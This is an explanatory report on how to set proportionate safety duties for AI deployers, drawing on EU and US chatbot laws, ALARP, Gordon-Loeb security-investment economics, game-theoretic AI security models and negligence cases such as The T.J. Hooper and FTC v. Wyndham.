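# Setting proportionate safety obligations for AI deployers by risk, user population and firm size

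## Deployers, safeguards and the meanings of proportionate

An AI deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a clinic that runs a triage chatbot or a bank that scores loan applicants with software. The European Union and several US states now have laws that require some deployers to protect the people their systems affect, through measures such as human review, age checks or referral to a crisis line. People usually ask that these duties be "proportionate", meaning light for trivial uses and heavy for dangerous ones. But the word has several meanings, and a firm whose safeguards satisfy one may still fall short of another.

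The same language model (software that writes replies in ordinary prose) might handle returns for a clothing shop and run another firm's companion app, which teenagers talk to for hours in the evening. If the model makes up a returns deadline, a customer may lose the price of a coat, but can phone the shop to argue. If it replies badly to a fourteen-year-old who writes about suicide, the harm may be irreversible, and perhaps no adult knows about the conversation. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86 percent use AI. More than a third of those users had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

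The two cases differ in expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the people exposed. The deployer influences all of these because it chooses whom to admit, what personality the chatbot presents and how long a session may run. The company that trained the model may know little about these choices, which is the main argument for putting duties on deployers. The argument is weaker for faults in the model itself, because they appear in every deployment and the company that trained it can usually repair them once for less than a thousand deployers would spend working around them.

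California already treats the two cases differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, but excludes bots used only for customer service. It therefore requires a protocol against suicide and self-harm content for the companion app but not for the returns assistant. However, compliance may depend on subjective interpretations, such as whether repeated customer interactions amount to a sustained relationship, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A shop assistant that remembers customers and chats about their weekend comes closer to meeting the definition of a companion chatbot.

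### Providers, deployers and operators

The EU's AI Act has the fullest set of definitions, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces them. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so the shop is a deployer and the teenager is not.

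"Operator" means different things in different laws. In the AI Act, it covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others. In California's companion chatbot law, it means a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state, roughly what most people would call the company behind the app.

One firm can hold several roles under the EU AI Act, and the Act's *Recital 83* confirms that it must then meet the duties of each. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and uses it to score applicants is both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The companion app's owner did not train the model, but it built a system around it and sells that system under its own brand, so it is a provider. It is arguably a deployer too, since it runs the service day to day. The shop could also become a provider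 if it commissions a bespoke assistant and puts its own name on it, because it may then have "had a system developed". *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the definition leaves open how much control over an outside contractor makes the customer a provider.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* instead defines a deployer as a business that uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to materially influence a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan, a home or health care. The bank is also a deployer under this law, but it is not a "developer", Colorado's nearest term to provider, as long as it does not supply the system to others. The law does not cover the shop's returns assistant.

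### The main kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. Before anyone uses the system, a deployer can write a risk assessment, test the chatbot on difficult conversations, or exclude certain users. Excluding children, or treating them differently, requires age assurance, which is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, such as checking an identity document or using a signal from the user's phone.

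Other safeguards work during the conversation. Disclosure tells people that they are talking to a machine. An output filter checks the model's draft reply and blocks it if it contains, for example, encouragement to self-harm. Crisis referral puts a user who mentions suicide in touch with a hotline. Time limits and break reminders reduce exposure, and parental controls let an adult adjust the settings. Adam's Law, which California's governor signed in September 2026, requires nearly all of these safeguards for child users of companion chatbots from July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law lets operators skip age assurance if they give every user the protections meant for children.

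When a system helps to decide something about a person, the central safeguard is human review. Someone who approves every recommendation is still technically a human reviewer, and the Colorado General Assembly tried to rule that out. It required the reviewer to have authority to override the decision and training for the job, to consider the available primary evidence, and not to default to the system's output. A consumer who gets an adverse decision can ask for such a review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which makes the duty itself subject to a proportionality test.

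Records, a channel for reporting incidents and independent audits mostly help after something has gone wrong. They prevent little immediate harm, but they make it possible to find a fault and stop it recurring.

These safeguards differ in how their costs grow. A filter or a disclosure is expensive to build but costs very little per user to run. The cost of human review rises roughly in proportion to the number of cases.

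### Three meanings of proportionate

In EU law, proportionality limits what public authorities may demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a policy article in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) set out its three parts. A measure is suitable if it meets a minimum level of effectiveness in pursuing a legitimate aim. It is necessary if no less restrictive means would be equally effective. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

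The article weighs the systemic-risk evaluations that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must carry out. It plots each evaluation on a graph of burden against effectiveness, meaning how much the evaluation reveals about the risk. The suitability step sets a minimum level of effectiveness. The necessity step removes any evaluation that another could match or beat at lower burden. The remaining evaluations form a frontier, and the balancing step selects a point on it. The worked example compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval imposes little burden because the model is shown the code in which the testers have planted a flaw, so failure is reassuring but success proves little. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up, and CyberGym is the most demanding and apparently the most expensive. All three pass the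 necessity step, since each can reach some level of effectiveness at a burden that neither of the others can match. A regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require further testing only if the results look worrying.

The same reasoning can apply to deployers if harm prevented replaces information gained. An age check that most teenagers can defeat in a minute is not suitable. Requiring passports is not necessary if a signal from the phone identifies minors just as well. The test helps less with the balancing step, which Mougan and colleagues concede takes a normative judgment. They call weighing value against burden an open challenge.

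Cost-benefit balance is simpler. A firm adds protection until the next unit would cost more than the harm it prevents. The Gordon–Loeb model of information security spending is based on this logic, which gives a pound of cost the same weight as a pound of harm.

The standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, does not treat costs and benefits equally. It comes from British workplace safety law and from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case in which Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice (in money, time or trouble) needed to avert it. The employer is excused only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, explains in its staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, that a firm may have to act even when the costs exceed the benefits. There is no fixed limit on how far costs can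 exceed benefits, but HSE records rules of thumb from its nuclear division, which would accept costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones.

An example with invented figures shows the gap. Suppose the companion app has 100,000 teenage users, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a serious injury to which the chatbot contributes, and suppose that preventing one such injury is worth £1 million. Expected harm is 100,000 × 1/100,000 × £1 million, or £1 million a year. The firm considers three safeguards, in this order:

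| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Expected harm prevented | Cost ÷ benefit | Cost-benefit balance | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic crisis referral | £50,000 | £400,000 | 0.125 | Adopt | Adopt |
| Trained night staff who review flagged chats | £300,000 | £200,000 | 1.5 | Reject | Adopt |
| Staff who read every chat | £6,000,000 | £100,000 | 60 | Reject | Reject |

The night staff cost 1.5 times as much as the harm they prevent, so a cost-benefit calculation leaves them out. That ratio is below even the lowest of the rules of thumb, so under ALARP the firm should hire them. The residual risk is £600,000 a year under cost-benefit balance, or three serious injuries every five years, and £400,000 a year under ALARP, or two serious injuries every five years. Neither standard eliminates the risk, and HSE lists the belief that ALARP means no accidents among the common fallacies about it.

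The answer is sensitive to the inputs. If preventing an injury is worth £2 million, the night staff prevent £400,000 of harm for £300,000 and pass both tests. Some disagreements about which standard to apply are therefore about an injury's cost or likelihood, and for chatbots the likelihood is very uncertain. HSE advises firms to check whether their conclusion holds under different assumptions, especially when they are using the calculation to argue that they need do no more.

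The standards also differ in who must justify their position. Under ALARP, the firm must act unless it can show why it should not. Under the EU test, the authority imposing the measure must justify it, though courts allow some discretion where the facts are complex. A regulator who ordered the app to hire night staff could probably defend the order, because a burden one and a half times the benefit does not "clearly" outweigh it, at least when the numbers are this uncertain.

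Most workplaces never formally weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. Inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) compare a firm's controls with recognised good practice, and do that weighing only where there is none, as with a new technology. There is currently almost no recognised good practice for companion chatbots. One rich company's elaborate monitoring would not set the standard for every other firm, because HSE does not accept that a measure is reasonably practicable merely because a few firms have adopted it.

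The drafting of the AI Act produced a dispute over much the same point, although the Act does not use the term ALARP. The Commission's proposal required providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce residual risk "as far as possible", taking into account the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that this was unworkable, especially on a narrow reading, and contrasted it with European Parliament amendments that added reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. Their objection was sound, because "as far as possible", read literally, would require the companion app to pay people to read every chat.

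Developers of the most capable models often use a different measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes their growing reliance on marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to some baseline, and warns that they choose their baselines inconsistently. For the returns assistant, the fairly obvious baseline is the call centre it replaced. For the companion app, it could be a friend, a rival chatbot or an evening alone, and the app's assessed marginal risk depends on which is chosen.

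### Risk, users and firm size

Legislators can vary duties by the risk of the use, as the AI Act's tiers do; by who the users are, as Adam's Law does for children; or by the size of the firm, with exemptions or lighter paperwork for small ones. These criteria often lead to the same result. For a hospital chain's triage chatbot, all three support strict duties, because the use is risky, the patients are ill, and the chain can afford safeguards.

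The meanings of "proportionate" lead to different obligations for a firm with five employees and two million teenage users, which is quite possible when the firm rents its model. At the injury rate in the example above, expected harm is £20 million a year, yet by headcount the firm is one of the smallest businesses in the economy. Headcount is a tolerable proxy for danger in a factory, where more workers usually means more people near the machines, but a poor one for software. The AI Act's definition of risk does not resolve the conflict either, since it combines the probability of harm with its severity and leaves out the number of people exposed.

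Adam's Law favours users over small firms. The text on GovBuddy defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state, with exceptions for certain educational and workplace uses but none for small firms. According to a California Assembly analysis, the American Innovators Network objected that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. Mougan and colleagues give that kind of objection some support, because they would weigh burden relative to a provider's size and capacity. But they would also consider how far a firm's constraints are self-inflicted, as many are when a company with five staff opens its app to two million teenagers. Asquith's test weighs the risk against the sacrifice and makes no separate allowance for the employer's wealth.

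The start-ups' complaint is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Suppose an independent audit costs £200,000 whatever the size of the app, which is £2 a user for an app with 100,000 users and 10p for one with two million. A fixed cost like this weighs most on firms that are small in both senses. The night staff cost about £3 a user at either scale. For the larger app that means £6 million a year, which a free app with five employees may not have. An exemption based on headcount would leave that app's users with the £20 million of expected harm. Enforcing the duty in full might close the app, and its users would lose any benefit it gave them.

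## How much protection is worth buying

The three safeguards in the companion app example were each a yes-or-no decision, but most protection comes in degrees. A firm can test its chatbot for a week or a year, and hire one reviewer or twenty. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the standard economic account of where such spending should stop. Gordon and Loeb wrote about hackers and company data, but noted that their model could also inform the protection of other assets.

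### The Gordon–Loeb model

A firm holds something worth protecting, such as customer records. The potential loss, L, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. If a breach would cost $2 million and the chance of an attempt is 50 percent, L is $1 million. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attempt succeeds against the protection already in place, so the expected loss is vL. The firm can spend a further sum, z, on security.

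Extra spending of z lowers the probability that an attempt succeeds from v to S(z, v), which Gordon and Loeb call the security breach probability function. They assume that a perfectly safe system stays safe whatever the firm spends, and that with no extra spending the probability remains v. They also assume that each dollar reduces the probability by less than the dollar before it, and that the probability approaches zero without reaching it.

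The firm chooses z to maximise the expected loss it avoids minus the money it spends:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

A firm should stop spending more on protection when the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. This condition is −S′(z, v)L = 1, where S′ is the rate at which the breach probability changes with spending and L is the loss from a breach. If the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing extra.

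We have to specify the function S to calculate a figure. Gordon and Loeb worked through two families of functions, which the table below labels the power form and the exponential form. In both, the parameter *a* measures how effective spending is.

| | Power form | Exponential form |
|---|---|---|
| Breach function S(z, v) | v / (az + 1)^β, with β at least 1 | v^(az + 1) |
| Optimal spending, where positive | [(vβaL)^(1/(β + 1)) − 1] / a | ln(−avL ln v) / (−a ln v) |
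| Highest possible share of expected loss | 25% if β = 1, rising towards 37% as β grows | 37% |

The 37 percent is 1/e, where e is the base of natural logarithms, and is easiest to derive for the exponential form. Write k for −a ln v, which is positive because v is below 1. The breach function is then v multiplied by e^(−kz), and the stopping condition gives z = ln(kvL)/k. Dividing this by the expected loss, vL, gives ln(x)/x, where x is kvL. This share peaks at 1/e, when x equals e. So a firm facing either kind of function should spend at most about 37 percent of its expected loss, and usually much less.

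### Spending rises more slowly than risk

In the power form with β = 1, L = $1,000,000, v = 0.5 and a = 0.0001, the expected loss before any spending is $500,000. The first $10,000 of spending halves the breach probability, which saves $250,000. The sixth $10,000 saves about $11,900, but the seventh saves only about $8,900, less than the $10,000 it costs, so the firm should stop soon after $60,000. The optimum is (√50 − 1)/0.0001, or about $60,700.

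If L doubles to $2 million, optimal spending becomes (√100 − 1)/0.0001, which is $90,000. Twice the risk justifies only 48 percent more spending, because the optimum depends on the square root of the expected loss. The same formula gives these results for other sizes of loss:

| Potential loss L | Expected loss vL | Optimal spending | Share of expected loss | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
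| $20,000 | $10,000 | $0 | 0% | $10,000 |
| $80,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 25% | $20,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $60,700 | 12% | $70,700 |
| $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $90,000 | 9% | $100,000 |
| $10,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $213,600 | 4% | $223,600 |

On these assumptions, requiring security budgets to rise in proportion to expected harm would demand too much spending on the riskiest deployments or too little on moderately risky ones. The same table can be used to apply the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) standard. A firm that must keep spending until costs reach ten times the benefit spends as though its losses were ten times larger. With an L of $1 million, it would spend $213,600.

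The square-root result holds only if the price of protection does not change as the risk grows. That is roughly true of an output filter but not of human review, where doubling the number of users halves what each dollar achieves. If L doubles and a halves, optimal spending doubles, from $60,700 to $121,400. Whether a duty should grow in proportion to the number of users therefore depends on which safeguard it requires.

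### Why a very exposed system may get less

With the power form, optimal spending rises with vulnerability for a given potential loss. With the exponential form, however, spending does little to reduce risk when v is close to 1, so optimal spending can fall as vulnerability rises.

Gordon and Loeb illustrate this with L = $400,000 and a = 0.00001. Optimal spending peaks at about $47,000 when v is near 0.5. The firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1, because the system is already fairly safe, or above about 0.7, because protection costs too much for what it achieves. At v = 0.9, the first dollar saves only 38 cents. Their example of such high vulnerability is a company trying to hide its plan to sell a business unit when so many people know of it that watching them all would cost too much. A deployer trying to keep its chatbot's instructions secret from millions of curious users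 may be in a similar position.

Spending can also fall for the opposite reason. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) describes a hypothetical manufacturer that estimates the value and vulnerability of each of its databases, then adds spending $1 million at a time for as long as each addition saves at least that much. It spends $4 million on a database worth $100 million if the vulnerability is 20 percent, but only $3 million if it is 80 percent. The example assumes that money reduces vulnerability fastest where defences are weakest, and $3 million is enough to cut the 80 percent to about 1 percent.

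So the right amount to spend depends on how much the next dollar reduces vulnerability, not just on how high the vulnerability is. The advice to spend nothing also assumes that the firm keeps using the system, because Gordon and Loeb's model has no option to withdraw it. In their illustration, the firm spends nothing at v = 0.9 and expects to lose $360,000. Withdrawing a chatbot may be sensible when it is both dangerous and nearly impossible to protect.

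### Where the 37 percent limit fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their limit held for every breach function that met their assumptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) showed that it does not. In the counterexample, spending z reduces the breach probability to v(1 − z/b)^k until z reaches b, which removes the threat completely. If b equals the $500,000 expected loss in the example above and k is just over 2, the firm should spend about $250,000, half of its expected loss. Willemson also showed that reshaping the end of this curve can make it meet all of the original assumptions without changing the answer.

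Willemson then relaxed one technical requirement about the smoothness of the curve, which lets k fall towards 1. Each dollar then does almost as much good as the one before until the threat is gone, and optimal spending can approach 100 percent of expected loss. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou accept that the 37 percent rule does not always hold, but note that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov have extended it to a wide range of functions. Willemson's more damaging criticism is that there is no reason to think the two original families of curves describe any real case. The 37 percent limit holds only for certain curves, and nobody has established that AI safeguards follow them.

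It also fails when protection has a fixed cost. Suppose the protection in the example has no effect until the firm pays $200,000 for an independent audit. The firm should still buy the protection, at a total cost of about $261,000, or 52 percent of expected loss. If the audit cost more than about $369,000, the firm should buy no protection.

The inputs are also hard to measure. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple procedure for finding the probability of a threat or the vulnerability to it, and Gordon, Loeb and Zhou say that no "absolute procedure" reveals how productive spending is. In the example, the optimum falls to about $21,000 if a is ten times higher and rises to about $124,000 if a is ten times lower. If a is a fiftieth of its original value, spending is so ineffective that the firm should spend nothing. Few deployers could say which of these values of a applies to their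 crisis filter.

Gordon and Loeb assumed a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about the average outcome, so they excluded catastrophic losses. A firm that feared ruin would spend more. Their model also covers a single period with constant risks, which poorly describes attacks that come in waves. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to such attacks.

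### Losses that fall on users

L includes only the firm's own losses. If a companion app leaks its users' conversations, the firm pays for the clean-up and loses some customers, but the users suffer any embarrassment or blackmail. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou extended the model to include externalities by adding the losses of other organisations and individuals to the firm's private loss, which gives a total social cost.

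A firm that looks only at its private loss stops when the last dollar saves *the firm* a dollar. At that point, the same dollar is still saving its users something, so society would gain from further spending. Suppose that the firm in the example has a private L of $1 million and that its users stand to lose another $9 million, with v and a as before:

| | Firm counts only its own losses | Firm counts everyone's losses |
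|---|---|---|
| Spending | $60,700 | $213,600 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Expected loss to the firm | $70,700 | $22,400 |
| Expected loss to users | $636,400 | $201,200 |
| Total cost | $767,800 | $437,200 |

Moving from the first column to the second leaves the firm about $105,000 worse off and its users about $435,000 better off. A profit-maximising firm will not make that move unless customers or the law push it to. This is the economic case for legal duties, and it holds even when firms are careful and well informed. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers likewise warned of "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity (*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy*, 2018).

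The law could require the spending directly, or it could make the firm compensate users in full. Full compensation would make users' losses the firm's own, so the firm would choose to spend $213,600 without a regulator working out the figure. The Hand formula, an American test of negligence, also compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm. Compensation works badly when users cannot trace their harm to the firm or when the firm is too poor to pay. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, examined legal cases to estimate roughly how large the outside losses are and how far the legal system makes firms bear them.

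A regulator who sets the spending level needs the same uncertain inputs as the firm, plus an estimate of users' losses, which the firm may never have recorded. Errors are therefore likely, but requiring too much spending may be tolerable. Suppose the regulator assumes that total losses are ten times the firm's own and orders ten times the spending, about $607,000. That is nearly three times too much, but the total cost would be about $688,000, still less than the $767,800 that results from letting the firm choose its own spending. This comparison assumes that extra spending keeps reducing losses, which is doubtful for a filter that already catches nearly everything it can.

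Externalities can also make a firm spend too much. If better locks on one house send the burglar next door, the owner gains more than the neighborhood as a whole. Farrow and Szanton include such diversion among their extensions of the model. Diversion weakens the argument for requiring more protection wherever attackers can easily switch targets.

### When the firm also chooses how widely to deploy

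Gordon and Loeb take the thing to be protected as given. An AI deployer decides how widely to use a system and what to connect it to, and both decisions change the risk. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses its level of deployment, α, and its spending on defence, d, together. The firm's profit is:

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the capability of the AI system and μ is how ready the organisation is to use it. The first two terms are the productivity gain minus organisational costs that grow with scale. The fraction α/(α + d) is the probability of a breach, and λαθ is the damage it does, where λ reflects how severe breaches are for that firm. Wider deployment thus makes a breach both more likely and more damaging.

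Defence is worth buying only above a threshold. If λθ is 1 or less, the first dollar of defence saves no more than a dollar and the firm should buy none. Above that, the best level is:

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

A firm that doubles its deployment should therefore double its defence, which keeps the breach probability constant at 1/√(λθ). The breach probability function is Gordon and Loeb's power form with β = 1, v = 1 and a = 1/α, so each dollar of defence achieves less as deployment spreads. Choi's firm is like the deployer that must hire more reviewers as it gains users.

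Choi illustrates the model with λ values scaled from IBM's 2024 average breach cost for each sector, and sets θ and μ to 2. Without security risk, every firm would choose a deployment level of 4.

| Sector | λ | Firm's deployment | Firm's defence | Breach probability | Best deployment cap, counting harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.62 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 2.26 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.84 | 1.07 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
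| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

The probabilities cover only the extra exposure that AI creates, so the retail figure does not mean that 84 percent of shops suffer a breach. In the last column, Choi assumes that harm to outsiders adds 30 percent to the firm's own loss in retail, 100 percent in financial services and 150 percent in healthcare. Under these assumptions, a regulator who can limit deployment but not defence would ban this kind of AI use in healthcare.

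If a regulator could set both, Choi's formula would give a best deployment level of about 0.53 for financial services, twice the 0.26 in the table. This supports requiring safeguards rather than restricting use, at least where a regulator can check that the safeguards exist. Choi therefore treats deployment limits as a fallback and prefers rules on containment, such as giving a system access only to the data its task needs. A rule that only required more spending would raise d but might not reduce the damage from a breach.

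The paper's main finding is that better AI can lead a firm to use less of it. In the healthcare illustration, optimal deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then rises to 1.68 when capability reaches 5. This happens because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access before their controls are ready, so damage grows with capability. He cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but acknowledges that such surveys do not establish a link between excess privileges and capability. If a firm limits access, the effect weakens or disappears.

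Choi also assumes a single period, a breach severity that the firm cannot change within that period, and a passive attacker. He leaves out the possibility that better AI improves the firm's defences. The threshold and the proportional rule are clear predictions, but the numbers in the table are illustrations of the model, not estimates of what any sector should spend.

### When attackers respond to defences

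Assuming a passive attacker is a serious simplification, because some protection works by making an attack unprofitable. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) use a model in which one player moves first and the other observes that move before responding. The defender commits to its protection, and the attacker then decides how hard to look for a flaw in the AI system.

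The defender can buy faster discovery, which finds and fixes the flaw before anyone exploits it, or faster repair, which shortens the time for which a successful attack remains useful. Call these rates m and μ. The attacker gives up when:

m × μ ≥ V × r / c

V is the attacker's gain per unit of time from a working exploit, r is the rate at which effort finds flaws, and c is the cost of that effort. Because the two rates are multiplied together, a defender can make up for slow discovery by repairing flaws quickly.

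In the paper's baseline illustration, both rates equal 1 and the right-hand side equals 4, so the attacker is active and succeeds half the time. A compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time. If repair speed is fixed, the best policy depends on the price of discovery. At 2 or more per unit, the defender should buy no more discovery. Between 1 and 2, it should buy some and accept continued attacks. At 1 or less, it should buy enough to deter the attacker completely.

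Deterrence can be better than doing nothing and still not be the cheapest policy. Suppose that extra discovery costs 1.5 per unit and extra repair costs 2. Doing nothing leaves an expected loss of 4, while full deterrence costs 3.43. The cheapest policy is to buy a little discovery and rather more repair. Spending and remaining losses then total 3.03, but the attacker still has a one-in-three chance of success. If users and other outsiders lose at least another 4 per unit of time and the defender has to count that loss, full deterrence becomes the best choice.

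Faster repair sometimes shortens compromises without making them rarer. In one of the paper's experiments, a defender who can invest in both discovery and repair is compromised 58 percent of the time, the same as one who can invest only in discovery, but the average compromise time per opportunity falls from 0.58 to 0.25. Shorter compromises limit harm that builds up over time, as when an attacker keeps using a hijacked assistant, but they do little for someone whose private conversations leaked in the first minute.

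Majumdar and Chavan also prove a limit on the time needed to find and fix every flaw in a finite set. If there are N possible attacks and each round of testing finds any given one with probability at least ε, the chance that some remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 attacks and a 1 percent chance of finding each, 991 rounds are enough for 95 percent confidence. The proof assumes that repairs work and that later updates do not undo them. If the set keeps growing, for example because the system accepts longer conversations, some attacks can always remain even if testing eventually fixes each one.

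The deterrence result assumes an attacker who observes the defence, pays for the search in advance and stops when the expected gain no longer covers the cost. That may describe a criminal group choosing among targets, but it is a poorer fit for a teenager who breaks a chatbot's rules for fun. The paper's parameters are also illustrative, so a deployer would have to estimate an attacker's gains and costs before using the threshold to set a budget. If a companion app harms a user when nobody is attacking it, there is no attacker whose gains and costs could be estimated.

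## How courts judge whether security was reasonable

Courts usually examine a firm's security after it has failed, when a customer sues for compensation or a regulator seeks an order. Judges ask whether the firm took reasonable care, and they seldom have anything like Gordon and Loeb's curves to help them decide. American judges take much of their method from two opinions about sunken barges by Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York.

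### Learned Hand's barges

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank the last barge in each tow. The night before, the weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds about two hours before the tugs passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. Neither master heard it because the only radios aboard were their own sets, which did not work.

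In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held tugs liable for lacking working radios, even though most of the trade did without them. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A radio cost little, worked fairly reliably and gave crews warnings they could not get any other way. Hand limited the point to tugs towing long strings of heavy barges, which could barely manoeuvre in a storm.

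In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand found "no custom at all" about radios, since one line supplied them and the others left the matter to their crews. Where some had thought the device necessary, he said, they were right and the others "too slack". He therefore did not have to overrule a settled custom, although lawyers often cite the case to show that following industry custom is no defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also uses it to argue that voluntary frameworks for AI risk can gain legal force through negligence law, even where no statute imposes them.

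The ruling in *The T.J. Hooper*, which faulted tugs for lacking working radios, is closer than it looks to HSE's caution about measures that only a few firms have adopted, because the radios were cheap. Similarly, the evidence against a companion app would be better if a rival used an inexpensive crisis filter than if a rival employed costly night staff.

A danger can look obvious after a disaster. Hand had unusually good evidence of how it looked beforehand, because four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater that afternoon, partly because of a milder morning forecast, before their masters knew how bad the weather would get. For an AI deployer, the nearest equivalent would be records of what similar firms did when they saw the same warning signs.

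Hand expressed the test as algebra fifteen years later. In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted moorings in New York Harbor. Soon after, the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee, who was supposed to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

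The Second Circuit, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), had to decide whether the barge's owner should share the loss. Hand said there could be no general rule about when a bargee must be aboard, because the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if:

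B < P × L

Hand had no figures to put into the formula. He observed that moorings were more likely to fail in a crowded wartime harbour, and that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He did not decide whether this was also required at night, when he thought custom might control the answer, though custom could not settle every case.

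Suppose a clinic stores its triage chatbot's conversations with 20,000 patients. Thieves have a 2 percent chance of stealing them in any year, and a theft would do £100 of harm to each patient. L is therefore £2 million, and P × L is £40,000 a year. A second login step for staff would cost £8,000 a year, so a clinic that went without it would look careless. This calculation assumes that the extra step would prevent the theft, much as a bargee aboard would have saved the *Anna C*, but few security measures are that effective.

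### How much warning a firm is owed

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has applied similar reasoning to firms that lose their customers' data. Its governing statute bans "unfair" practices. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

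Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took the card details of more than 619,000 people and caused at least $10.6 million of fraud. The average was only about $17 a person, but the total was large because so many people were exposed. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text and had no firewalls at critical points. One hotel used "micros" as both the username and the password for remote access.

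In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015), the Third Circuit held that criminals' involvement does not excuse a firm from responsibility for harm it could foresee, rejecting Wyndham's argument that a victim of crime does not treat its customers unfairly. The court also rejected the defense that the FTC had never told Wyndham which security measures the law required. The statute calls for a cost-benefit analysis, which includes the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security and what stronger security would cost consumers, and a company "is not entitled to such precision as would eliminate all close calls".

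Wyndham also warned that the FTC would go on to sue supermarkets over banana peels. The judges replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if 619,000 customers slipped on its peels.

The court was ruling on the FTC's allegations at an early stage and never decided whether Wyndham's security was in fact unfair. The question of notice was easy because the FTC alleged that some protections were missing altogether, rather than weak, and because Wyndham could hardly call the third attack a surprise. A deployer's incident log could have the same effect. If it shows that a chatbot has failed twice in the same way, the firm will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the third failure.

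LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, did better in court. Someone had violated company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on its billing manager's computer. The program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A security company, Tiversa, downloaded the file and offered to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

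The FTC ordered LabMD to run a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards appropriate to its size and complexity, its activities and the sensitivity of the data. The Eleventh Circuit, in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), vacated the order because it did not make clear what LabMD had to do. The judges imagined a hearing at which the FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme must include a particular measure and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The court would have no basis in the order for deciding which expert was right, yet LabMD could face penalties of up to $41,484 for each day of violation.

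The order's wording is almost exactly what people mean by a proportionate duty. But the court objected only to the remedy, and assumed for the sake of argument that negligent security can be an unfair practice. It suggested that the FTC might have obtained an enforceable order to stop employees installing unauthorised programs. By the same logic, an order to "provide proportionate safeguards" for a chatbot would be much harder to enforce than an order to have trained staff review every flagged conversation within an hour.

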